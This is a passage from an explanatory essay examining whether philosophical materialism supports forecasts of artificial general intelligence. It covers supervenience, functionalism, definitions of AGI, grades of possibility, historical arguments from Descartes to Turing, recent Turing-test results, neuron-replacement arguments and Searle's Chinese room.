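# Philosophical materialism and its bearing on forecasts of artificial general intelligence

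## What do materialism, artificial general intelligence and a forecast mean here?

Materialism is the philosophical view that everything about the mind is physical, or that physical facts determine it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks at least as well as humans do. Many people who expect AGI connect it to materialism by arguing that the brain is a physical thing, so a machine can do what the brain does. Some of them also predict the year or decade in which AGI will arrive.

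The argument is hard to assess, largely because people use each of its terms in several senses. For example, a philosopher who denies that a computer could ever feel pain may not disagree with an engineer who expects software to do all office work by 2035.

### Materialism and its rivals

The word "materialism" entered English in the late seventeenth century. Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, two philosophers of the Vienna Circle, introduced "physicalism" in the 1930s. Some writers prefer the newer word because some physical things, such as gravity, are not matter in the old sense of inert stuff. Many philosophers now use the two words interchangeably, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001), and the choice does not affect the argument about machines.

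Philosophers usually use the idea of supervenience to make "everything is physical" more precise. One set of properties supervenes on another when things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. David Lewis illustrated this with a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or a blank at each point of a grid, so two such pictures cannot differ in symmetry or clutter unless their dots differ. Materialists likewise hold that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Stated exactly, supervenience physicalism is true of our world if and only if every possible world that duplicates ours physically also duplicates it in every other respect.

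The duplicate has to be of the whole world, because a copy of one object may leave out something that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* describes a forger who reproduces an El Greco down to the last molecule. Her canvas is still a forgery, since El Greco did not paint it. Thoughts may also depend on more than the thinker's brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* discusses examples that seem to show that the content of a mental state depends partly on the thinker's environment. A materialist can accept this, because the environment is physical too, but copying a brain would then not copy everything that determines a mind.

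Supervenience is weak as a definition of materialism because it is a pattern of covariation (*Supervenience*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science), and two things can vary together without being of the same nature. "Necessitation dualists", for example, hold that physical facts necessitate mental facts but are distinct from them, so they pass the duplicate test although they are not materialists. Most philosophers accept this and look for a stronger definition, though every candidate has problems of its own. This weakness matters less than it sounds for questions about machines, since a necessitation dualist and a materialist expect the same mind in any physical duplicate of our world. The larger limitation is that the test covers only exact physical duplicates, and a computer is not a physical duplicate of a brain.

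Materialists also disagree about what mental states are. Identity theorists hold that each type of mental state is a type of physical state, so that pain is a particular kind of activity in the nervous system. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects rather than its material, which is why so much of the dispute over silicon minds concerns functionalism. Eliminativists believe that some of the states in everyday psychology, perhaps including beliefs, do not exist, just as the demons once blamed for illness do not exist. Emergentist materialists hold that mind cannot exist without matter, but that complex material systems have new mental properties that cannot readily be reduced to physical ones.

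Among those who reject materialism, substance dualists believe that some things with mental properties, such as souls, are not physical. Property dualists accept that every particular thing is physical but believe that some, such as people, also have mental properties wholly distinct from their physical ones. Panpsychists believe that mind, in some very simple form, is a basic feature of all matter. Idealists such as George Berkeley believe that everything, including rocks and brains, is mental. Denying materialism, as all four positions do, does not by itself rule out intelligent machines.

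### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) reprints his definition, in which he adds that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg coined the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and that Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book.

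The definitions that followed differ mainly because their proponents measure different things. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether the machine must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by what systems can already do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher François Chollet instead measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

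Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define "human-level" rather than "economy-level" AI by comparing machines with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. On their scale, where 100 per cent is AGI, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the totals are out of date, but the scores in individual areas are still instructive. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. If AGI means the ability to do the full range of human cognitive tasks, a system with one lasting gap like this is not AGI, however high its average score.

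Definitions of AGI also differ in which humans they compare machines with. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, set their "Competent AGI" level at the median performance, on most cognitive tasks, of adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A machine that plays chess better than most adults but worse than most club players would do well against the general sample and badly against the skilled one. Morris and colleagues do not require physical skills, whereas Burnell and colleagues include motor movements among the outputs covered by one of their ten faculties.

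The choice of definition can change whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current generative systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He judged the same evidence against five families of definition, and only the family based on task performance supported the claim. The economic family gave no verdict without evidence that machines were replacing labour, and the other three did not support the claim. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so this is more a worked example than a measurement. He also doubts that better evidence alone will end the disagreement, because calling something intelligent is partly a value judgement and because some of those who set the threshold profit from where it lies.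 Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to tie AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, a threshold that, if the report is accurate, has very little to do with cognition.

### Performance, process and experience

A machine might share three things with a human being: performance, process and experience. Performance is what the machine can do, and process is how it does it. A machine has experience if it is conscious, meaning that there is "something it is like" to be that machine, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase.

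Chess shows that human-level performance, a human-like process and feeling need not occur together. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player in history, yet Goldfeder and colleagues remark that it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. One such program, Stockfish, searches enormous numbers of positions, whereas a grandmaster examines a few promising moves. Stockfish therefore exceeds human performance without using the human process, and hardly anyone thinks it minds losing. A program that retraced a beginner's thinking step by step, oversights included, would use a human process and lose most of its games. We could not tell from its results whether it felt anything as it lost, and philosophers disagree about whether we could tell from its workings. One can also imagine a machine that felt dismay at losing its queen but still chose its moves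 badly, by a method no human uses.

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished consciousness in Nagel's sense from "access consciousness", which is the availability of information for reasoning, reflection and the control of action. Access consciousness counts as process, since it concerns how information moves through a system. Only consciousness in Nagel's sense is experience. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), abilities such as finding one's way in space, working out what other people believe and monitoring one's own thinking can in principle exist without experience.

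Morris and colleagues make "capabilities, not processes" their first principle for defining AGI, and they count consciousness as a process. There is good reason to distinguish consciousness from the process by which a system reaches an answer. Researchers can trace how a system reaches an answer, and Morris and colleagues allow that such work may one day support measures of process. But they also say that scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in machines.

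Many people think intelligence should not be judged by performance. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes a "process-centric" view, which holds that genuine intelligence has to replicate human-like cognitive processes. Its supporters often also require consciousness and real understanding. John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind", a much stronger claim than that it gets the right answers. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge the view that a machine without experience would only simulate intelligence, but set it aside because it offers engineers no test that could prove it false.

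The distinction between performance and process is not always clear in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues score what systems can do, but they choose narrow tests so that a system cannot make up for a missing ability with a roundabout strategy. This is a step towards asking how a system does the work. Burnell and colleagues stay closer to measuring performance alone, and think artificial systems will likely have cognitive processes that humans lack.

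The statement that a machine "approximates human cognition" can mean that it matches human results, that it works the way a human mind does, or that it has an inner life like ours. Most forecasts concern only the results. In one survey that Aguilera Briones cites, for instance, experts estimated when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine could do that without working like a human mind or having any experience. Someone who denies that machines can be conscious therefore has no reason yet to doubt such a forecast. They would also have to show that some of the tasks require consciousness, which is a separate and more contestable claim.

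### Forecasts and grades of possibility

A forecast of AGI assigns probabilities to the dates when it might arrive, and some probability to its never arriving. In the survey just mentioned, experts put the chance of AGI at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. A full forecast would give such a figure for every year. The figures can only rise or stay level over time, and they need not reach 100 per cent.

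The share for "never" changes how one should read a date. Let *n* be the probability that AGI never arrives, and let *G(t)* be the probability that it arrives by year *t* on the assumption that it arrives at some point. The overall probability of AGI by year *t* is then

*F(t)* = (1 − *n*) × *G(t)*.

A hypothetical forecaster gives "never" a probability of 20 per cent and thinks that AGI, if it comes, is as likely as not to come by 2050. Her overall probability for 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. Her even-odds year is later, because her conditional probability, *G(t)*, has to reach 62.5 per cent before her overall probability, *F(t)*, reaches 50. If she gave "never" more than 50 per cent, she would have no even-odds year, although she could still say "2050, if it happens". Two people who both name 2050 may therefore hold quite different views. "Never" includes the possibility that governments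 could ban the work for good or that civilisation could collapse first, as well as the possibility that AGI is impossible.

People who say that AGI is "possible" may mean anything from a bare lack of contradiction to a real prospect within their lifetimes. It helps to separate four grades:

- Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction.
- It is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it.
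- It is feasible with human resources if people could bring together enough knowledge, energy, material and time to make it.
- It is likely by a given year if, all things considered, it will probably exist by then.

Chess again gives a case that passes the weaker tests and fails the stronger ones. A table listing the best move for every legal position involves no contradiction, and no known law of nature forbids it. Programmers have completed such tables for endings with seven pieces or fewer. But the whole game has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, no industry on Earth could compute and store them all, and nobody expects a full table by 2050.

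Goldfeder and colleagues object to defining AGI as a machine that is good at every computable task. They argue that no such machine is possible, because finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. That seems right, but the same objection is much less convincing against the definition of Morris and colleagues. Human specialists, between them, already reach that definition's required standard on cognitive tasks with finite brains and finite energy.

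The four grades put a ceiling on any forecast. For any year *t*,

P(AGI by *t*) ≤ P(feasible) ≤ P(physically possible) ≤ P(logically possible).

A forecaster who gives AGI a 70 per cent chance of being feasible cannot consistently give it more than a 70 per cent chance of arriving by any date. The chance of arrival can be much lower, however. Philosophical arguments about the mind mostly concern physical possibility, and someone who is certain that AGI is physically possible can still put its chance of arriving by 2050 at 5 per cent.

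## How does the argument from a physical mind to a thinking machine run?

Getting from a physical brain to a date for AGI takes five steps.

1. Physical processes carry out human cognition.
2. Those processes are computable, meaning that a computer could reproduce them closely enough.
3. A system that performs the same function in another material, such as silicon, has the same ability.
4. People have, or could get, the knowledge, energy and time to build such a system.
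5. They will build it by a given date.

Steps 1 to 3 together would make AGI physically possible. Step 4 would make it feasible, and only step 5 is a forecast.

Materialism supports only step 1, and step 1 could be true even if materialism were false. A property dualist who believes that pain has a nonphysical quality can still agree that physical processes are enough for remembering, planning and solving problems.

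A materialist can reject any of the other steps. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the mind depends on undiscovered physics that no computer could reproduce. He therefore denies step 2 and the physical Church-Turing thesis, which says that a computer can reproduce any physical process. An identity theorist, who holds that a mental state is identical to a kind of nerve activity, may deny step 3, a form of substrate independence. A neuroscientist could accept both steps and still think the brain too complicated for people ever to copy. Someone who thinks AGI feasible may still expect governments to ban it.

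But the five steps describe only one route to AGI. If one of them fails, a machine might still match human performance by a process unlike the brain's, as Stockfish does at chess. To rule out AGI, someone who doubts that a computer could reproduce a brain also needs a reason to think that no other program could achieve it.

### The existence proof

A shorter version of the argument leaves out the computer. Brains are physical and have general intelligence, so general intelligence is physically possible. People sometimes call this an "existence proof", a term from mathematics for showing that something is possible by producing an example.

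The blogger Andy Masley makes this argument in *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI*. He defines a machine as anything physical that turns inputs into outputs by following rules, which may involve chance. If physicalism is true, the brain is a machine in this sense. Since billions of human brains already exist, a machine that can do everything the brain can do is therefore possible in principle.

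This argument is hard for a materialist to reject, and it proves that general intelligence, unlike perpetual motion, doesn't violate the laws of nature. But much of the conclusion comes from defining "machine" broadly enough to include human beings, and people who doubt that engineers will build AGI already accept that humans develop the ability to think.

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) noticed the same difficulty in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* when defining a thinking machine. He wanted to exclude "men born in the usual manner". He also thought that biologists might one day rear a complete person from a single skin cell, and that we would not be inclined to call this constructing a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers. Under that restriction, a brain no longer counts as an example of a thinking machine, so the argument depends on steps 2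 and 3.

The Sun is an existence proof of the same kind. It shows that nuclear fusion can release energy for billions of years, but it confines its fuel with gravity that no power station can reproduce. Engineers have to confine the fuel in some other way, and they cannot learn from the Sun whether any other way will be economical.

### Descartes, Hobbes and La Mettrie

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes made one of the earliest forecasts about thinking machines, predicting that nobody would ever build one. He imagined machines that looked like us and imitated our actions, and proposed two tests that would always expose them. The first was conversation. He could easily conceive of a machine that uttered words, and even one that cried out in pain when touched in a particular place, but it would never arrange its words to give a fitting reply to whatever people said in its presence,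 as even the dullest person can. The second was generality. A machine might do many things as well as we do or better, as a clock does at measuring time, but it would fail at others, which would show that it did not act from knowledge.

Descartes was a dualist who believed that the rational soul could not arise from matter, but his argument for his prediction is closer to engineering. He wrote that reason is "an universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each action. He concluded that no machine could have enough different parts to cope with everything that happens in life. He called this "morally" impossible, meaning so unlikely that one can disregard it in practice. In terms of the four grades of possibility, he denied that such a machine was feasible but did not claim that the idea was contradictory.

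The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes came much closer to the modern argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that human art can make "an artificial animal", because life is only a kind of motion. In Part I he defined reason as "nothing but Reckoning", or adding and subtracting. A lawyer, for example, adds the laws to the facts to find whether what someone did was right or wrong. If that is all reasoning is, a machine that could reckon could reason. Hobbes did not predict such a machine, and the artificial man in his book is the state. His definition of reasoning, which is a separate claim from his materialism, is what brings him close to step 2. A materialist who thought that reasoning was nothing like arithmetic would have had no grounds to expect a calculating machine to reason.

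Descartes had treated animals as machines without reason, and the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie argued in *Man a Machine* (1747) that human beings are machines too. He pointed out that sleep, hunger and drugs change the mind by changing the body. This is evidence for step 1, but it isn't decisive, because Descartes also held that the soul is closely joined to the body and would have expected wine to affect the soul. Jacques de Vaucanson had recently built a mechanical flute player and duck, and La Mettrie thought that a talking machine could no longer be considered impossible.

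The history is more complicated than a split between materialists who expected thinking machines and dualists who did not. The abstract of a talk hosted by two research centres, TAIGA and Humlab, traces the belief in AGI to a philosophy of mind that sees no inherent connection between life and intelligence, and links that philosophy to the mechanistic science of the seventeenth century. Descartes also separated life from intelligence, since he thought that animals lived without reasoning, but he concluded that machines could not be intelligent.

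### Turing's argument

Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a computer, and has to decide which is which. The test measures performance, and Turing chose it partly because it lets the interrogator raise almost any subject, from sonnets to chess.

Turing's paper also contains an answer to Descartes's point about parts, although Turing did not present it as one. A digital computer has a store, a unit that carries out simple operations, and a control that makes sure the stored instructions are followed in the right order. If a machine moves between a finite number of distinct states, a table can list which state follows each combination of state and input. A computer that holds this table can work out what the machine would do and do the same. Given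 enough storage and speed, one computer can therefore imitate any machine of this kind with a change of program, without needing a new arrangement of parts for each action. Turing called such computers "universal machines", which is close to Descartes's phrase for reason. Universality does not show that a program for general reason exists, but it means that Descartes's argument about parts can no longer rule one out.

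Turing accepted that the nervous system does not move between distinct states. A small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. He answered with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answers, but it could give the right sort of answer. If asked for the value of pi, the digital computer might choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. So Turing needed only a modest form of step 2, in which the computer behaves as some person might without having to track any particular brain.

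Turing supported step 3 with the case of Charles Babbage, who planned a computer with no electrical parts in the nineteenth century. Because that machine could in principle have done what modern computers do, Turing concluded that electricity could not matter in theory, and that the use of electricity in both nerves and computers was a superficial resemblance. He said we should look instead for "mathematical analogies of function". The example works well for calculation, but it doesn't show whether thinking, too, can be done without electricity.

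Turing did not base any of this on materialism. He considered the theological objection that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God has given souls to people but not to animals or machines. He did not accept any part of it, but replied on its own terms. He thought the objection limited God's power, since an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant with a good enough brain. God could do the same for a machine, and its builders, like parents, would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". Someone who accepts this reply could reject step 1 and still expect machines to think.

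Turing had doubts about the physical picture. He believed that the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming", and that anyone who accepted it would soon have to give up the idea that our bodies move only according to the known laws of physics and others somewhat like them. He called the resulting argument against his view "quite a strong one", and proposed putting the players of the imitation game in a telepathy-proof room. He still expected thinking machines despite these doubts, and the evidence he had in mind has not held up.

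Turing spent more effort on feasibility. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he thought 10⁹ would be enough to play the imitation game. Machine components were already about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He saw programming as the main difficulty. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, about sixty people working for fifty years might write the program, if they never threw anything away. He suggested it would be quicker to write a program like a child's mind and then teach it.

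From this he predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. He also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He labelled both predictions conjectures and admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". Most of the paper answers objections, and answering them well gives no reason to expect thinking machines by 2000 rather than 2100.

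### Newell and Simon

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two American founders of AI research, turned a version of the argument into a scientific hypothesis. In a 1975 lecture, they proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action. Such a system is a physical device that stores symbols, combines them into larger structures and transforms those structures according to rules. A digital computer is the standard example.

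"Sufficient" means that a large enough symbol system, organised in the right way, can be generally intelligent. If that is true, AGI is possible without copying a brain. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, must be a symbol system. The hypothesis goes far beyond materialism, since a materialist who thought that brains work in some other way would reject the necessity claim.

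Most AI programs written between the 1950s and 1990 used symbols that stood for recognisable things, such as "dog" and "tail". Today's language models mostly rely on very large sets of numbers, which training adjusts. If such a system reached general intelligence, that would be evidence against the claim that symbols are necessary for it, unless "symbol" also covers those numbers. With that broader meaning, the hypothesis would amount to little more than the claim that computers can be intelligent.

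### How the forecasts fared

In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. As of 2026, no machine can do every human job. In 1958 he and Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, but in 1997, thirty-nine years after the prediction. Someone can therefore be right about steps 1 to 3 and still be a poor guide to step 5.

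Turing's forecast is easier to check because he specified the test. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced ten of thirty judges that it was human, but the sample was small and judges could attribute many of its mistakes to the boy's age and imperfect English. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much better experiment, and they released the results in 2025 and later published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

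As in Turing's game, each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the human. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that 126 students and 158 online participants took part. The researchers told some models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang, and told others only that they were taking part in a Turing test. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison. They then repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes of conversation.

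| System | Persona | Minutes | Judged human | Interrogator right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 5 | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 5 | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | no | 5 | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5 | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 | 59% | 41% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 15 | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | no | 15 | 17% | 83% |

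Turing predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met that standard even without a persona, about 25 years later than he expected. Jones and Bergen set a higher standard, that interrogators choose the machine at least as often as the real person, and only the models with a persona met it.

Turing's hardware estimate was less accurate than it appears from these figures. He allowed 10⁹ binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes. Ordinary computers had that much by 2000, but nobody then knew how to write the program. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 binary digits each take up about 6,500 times the storage he allowed. A smaller model might have done as well, since most of what a large one stores never comes up in a five-minute chat.

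It is less clear what the result shows about intelligence. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and doubts that Turing had such traits in mind. He also notes that the models could play a human character but were worse at working out for themselves which character to play. The same model scored 36 or 73 per cent depending on its instructions, which supports his point and means that part of the success is due to the people who wrote them.

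The experiment still counts against Descartes's prediction that no machine would ever give fitting replies to what people say, because these machines do. No machine has yet passed his more demanding test of generality, which requires coping with "all the occurrences of life". A dualist can accept that machines converse and still believe in the soul, just by giving up Descartes's belief that conversation requires one.

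### Recent versions

In a 2016 TED talk, the American writer Sam Harris argued that people will eventually build machines more intelligent than themselves. His three premises were that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that we will go on improving our intelligent machines, and that human beings are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. He supported the first with the existence proof that matter has already produced general intelligence in our brains. But calling intelligence "information processing" also assumes that the processing is what matters and that a computer could do it, which the existence of brains does not establish. A forecast of AGI does not need the third premise, which concerns machines that surpass us.

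Harris also argued that the rate of progress does not matter, because any progress will get us there in the end. This does not follow, because a machine could improve forever without reaching human ability. Suppose it starts 30 points short on some scale and gains 10 points in the first year, then 5, then 2.5, with the gain halving each year. It will never gain more than 20 points in total. Harris must therefore also assume that progress will not level off too soon. Materialism has no bearing on that assumption, which is about engineering and economics.

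The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a still shorter version when he accepted an honorary degree from the University of Toronto in June 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* quotes him as saying that "the brain is a biological computer" and asking why a digital one could not do the same things. In calling the brain a computer, he already accepts step 2, and with his question he invites the audience to accept step 3 unless they can think of an objection. His confidence may come more from experience than from the argument. According to the University of Toronto's *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development*, he was struck as a teenager that humans clearly learn and computers clearly don't. He later helped build AlexNet, the 2012 program that learned to recognise objects far more accurately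 than its rivals. AlexNet is evidence about what engineers can achieve, which his remark about biological computers leaves out.

Masley is more careful about how much follows. He argues for physicalism because current physics is nearly correct and allows only physical things to affect other physical things, so anything non-physical could make no practical difference. A critic could reply that physics describes how physical things affect one another, and that it is a further claim that nothing else affects them. Masley acknowledges that there are good arguments against physicalism, and cites a survey in which 52 per cent of philosophers, and 60 per cent of philosophers of mind, accepted it or leaned towards it.

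He also recognises that step 3 needs a separate argument. He imagines replacing one neuron with a chip that sends the same signals at the same times, then another, until most of the brain is silicon, and he argues that neither behaviour nor experience would change along the way. He assumes for the sake of argument that such chips could exist. He does not claim that the brain is a computer, and he does not use these arguments to predict a date. He writes that a machine that fully mimics the brain might be thousands of years away and need a kind of science that we cannot yet imagine, or it might arrive tomorrow.

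## If the mind is physical, does it matter what it is made of?

Masley's thought experiment with the chips is an argument for step 3, the claim that a system performing the same function in a different material has the same ability. That claim does not follow from materialism, and one of the main materialist theories of mind counts against it.

The British philosopher U. T. Place (1956) and his colleague J. J. C. Smart (1959) argued that sensations are brain processes in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. On this view, called the identity theory, pain is a brain process rather than something further that the brain produces. If pain is the activity of certain nerve fibres, a machine without nerve fibres feels no pain, even if it behaves as though it does.

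### From brain states to functions

In 1967 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that an identity theorist has to find one physical and chemical state shared by every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus. The octopus's brain evolved separately from ours and has a very different layout, so Putnam thought it unlikely that any such state existed. One counterexample would refute the theory. If a person and an octopus can both be hungry, and different physical states underlie their hunger, then hunger is not identical to either state. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the possibility that different physical states can underlie the same kind of mental state.

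Putnam proposed functionalism instead. On this view, pain is roughly whatever state bodily damage usually causes and that in turn causes distress and attempts to escape. The philosopher Eric Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, explains the idea by comparing thinking with timekeeping. Gears, sand, water and electronics can all keep time if they change at regular intervals and keep count. Functionalists also care about what happens inside a system. The chess program Stockfish and a grandmaster may choose the same move, but a functionalist can deny that they share a mental state because their internal states interact so differently.

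The argument that a mind could be made of silicon therefore depends on functionalism, not materialism. Putnam pointed out that functionalism is compatible even with dualism, since a soul whose states had the right causes and effects would also have a mind.

But functionalism alone doesn't imply that a computer could have a mind. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth distinguishes it from computational functionalism, which adds the claim that the relevant organisation is computational. Digestion is a function, but it isn't a computation, and it needs particular chemicals. A functionalist who thinks the mind is like digestion in this respect can still deny that silicon could support one.

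The American philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro believe that multiple realizability is much rarer than most functionalists have supposed. In a 2016 book that Seth quotes, they say that it occurs only when "relevantly the same function is performed in relevantly different ways". A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one with the same levers are not an example, because they pull the cork in the same way, but a corkscrew and a device that forces the cork out with compressed air are.

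Many supposed examples from biology fail this test. Octopus hunger may differ so much from human hunger that they are not the same mental state, or the two nervous systems may produce hunger in similar ways. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that neuroscientists routinely match brain areas across species, which would make little sense if each species had its own way of producing the same mental state.

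This weakens Putnam's case against the identity theory, but it does less damage to step 3 than one might expect. Seth notes that if silicon parts affected one another in all the relevant ways that neurons do, Polger and Shapiro would not count the result as multiple realization, because it would be like the aluminium corkscrew. Seth doubts that silicon can match neurons so closely. If only performance matters, however, a system could work differently from the brain and do just as well, as the compressed-air device does in getting the cork out.

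### Replacing neurons one at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known version of the neuron-replacement argument, which he called "fading qualia", in 1995. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers first supposes, as his opponent claims, that a silicon copy of a person's brain would have no experience even though it had the same organisation. We can then imagine a long series of brains between the person's and the copy, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip. Every chip gives the same outputs as its neuron in all circumstances, so everyone in the series behaves in the same way.

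If the silicon copy has no experience, then experience has to disappear somewhere along the series. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would make the difference between full experience and none, which is hard to believe. If it faded gradually, someone in the middle of the series would have only a faint experience of a red shirt, yet sincerely insist that the red is vivid. He would be rational and attentive, with nothing impairing his thinking, but wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds this very implausible too, and concludes that the silicon copy would have the same experiences as the person. Chalmers is a dualist, and he allows that such a confused being is conceivable. His claim is about the laws of nature in our world.

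The Oxford philosopher Stephen Law gave a simpler version in 2026, which NDTV reported. The replacement takes a year, and Law asks whether you would notice and whether your consciousness would gradually fade. He compares the process to fitting a new carburettor, which only has to take in petrol and air and pass them to the pistons. The result is "a conscious machine", he says, "or at least that's the argument".

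Law's question about noticing is less helpful than it seems, because the devices reproduce everything that leads to your speech. You would say that nothing had changed even if something had. The comparison with a carburettor also makes the conclusion look easier to reach than it is. We know that a carburettor's job is to supply fuel and air, but a neuron may contribute more to consciousness than passing on signals.

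According to Seth, Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on the material, it would change as the chips went in, and calling that change implausible just assumes that the material doesn't matter. Seth adds that a person's experience could change without their noticing.

Other critics deny that the chips could do everything the neurons did. Seth attributes this objection to the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao. A neuron's activity depends on its metabolism, electric fields and very fine timing. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's chemical messengers, spreads freely through cell membranes, so artificial neurons would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful chemicals. A chip has no such chemicals to clear, but it would still have to fire at the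 same moments because other cells receive those signals. If the chips cannot match the neurons, the person's behaviour will change as the neurons are replaced, and there is no reason to expect experience to stay the same.

This second objection matters more for forecasts. A forecast of performance depends on silicon being able to do the brain's work. Chalmers and Law assume that it can in order to argue about experience, so their argument does not support the part of step 3 that a forecaster needs. Cao's examples are evidence against an exact replacement, but weaker evidence against a useful one, because people's brains differ from one another and Turing asked only that a machine behave as some person might.

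### The Chinese room

John Searle argued in 1980, with his Chinese room thought experiment, that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but Searle says he would still understand no Chinese. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols according to rules, so he concludes that no computer understands anything just because it runs a program.

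The usual answer, known as the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, much as a processor is one part of a computer, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the characters, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word meant "hamburger".

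A defender of the systems reply can say that someone who memorised the rulebook would have two sets of mental states in one head, and that the English speaker would have no access to the other set. Searle thought this absurd. The example alone probably can't settle the matter, because no one could memorise such a rulebook and we have no experience of anything like it. Whether people attribute understanding to the system will depend on whether they already think the right organisation is enough for it.

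The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland rejected the systems reply but still thought Searle was wrong. In 1990 they compared him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic. Michael Kary and Martin Mahner, in *How Would You Know if You Synthesized a Thinking Thing?* (2002), reply that the comparison is unfair. Visible light needs fields that oscillate about 5 × 10¹⁴ times a second, far faster than anyone can wave a magnet, whereas Searle lets the symbols move however and as fast as the program requires.

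Searle stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are perfect, whether or not it understands them. A company could use the room to reply to letters in Chinese. Searle is arguing about what goes on inside a successful machine, and he gives no reason to think that engineers will fail to build one.

### Materialists who think the material matters

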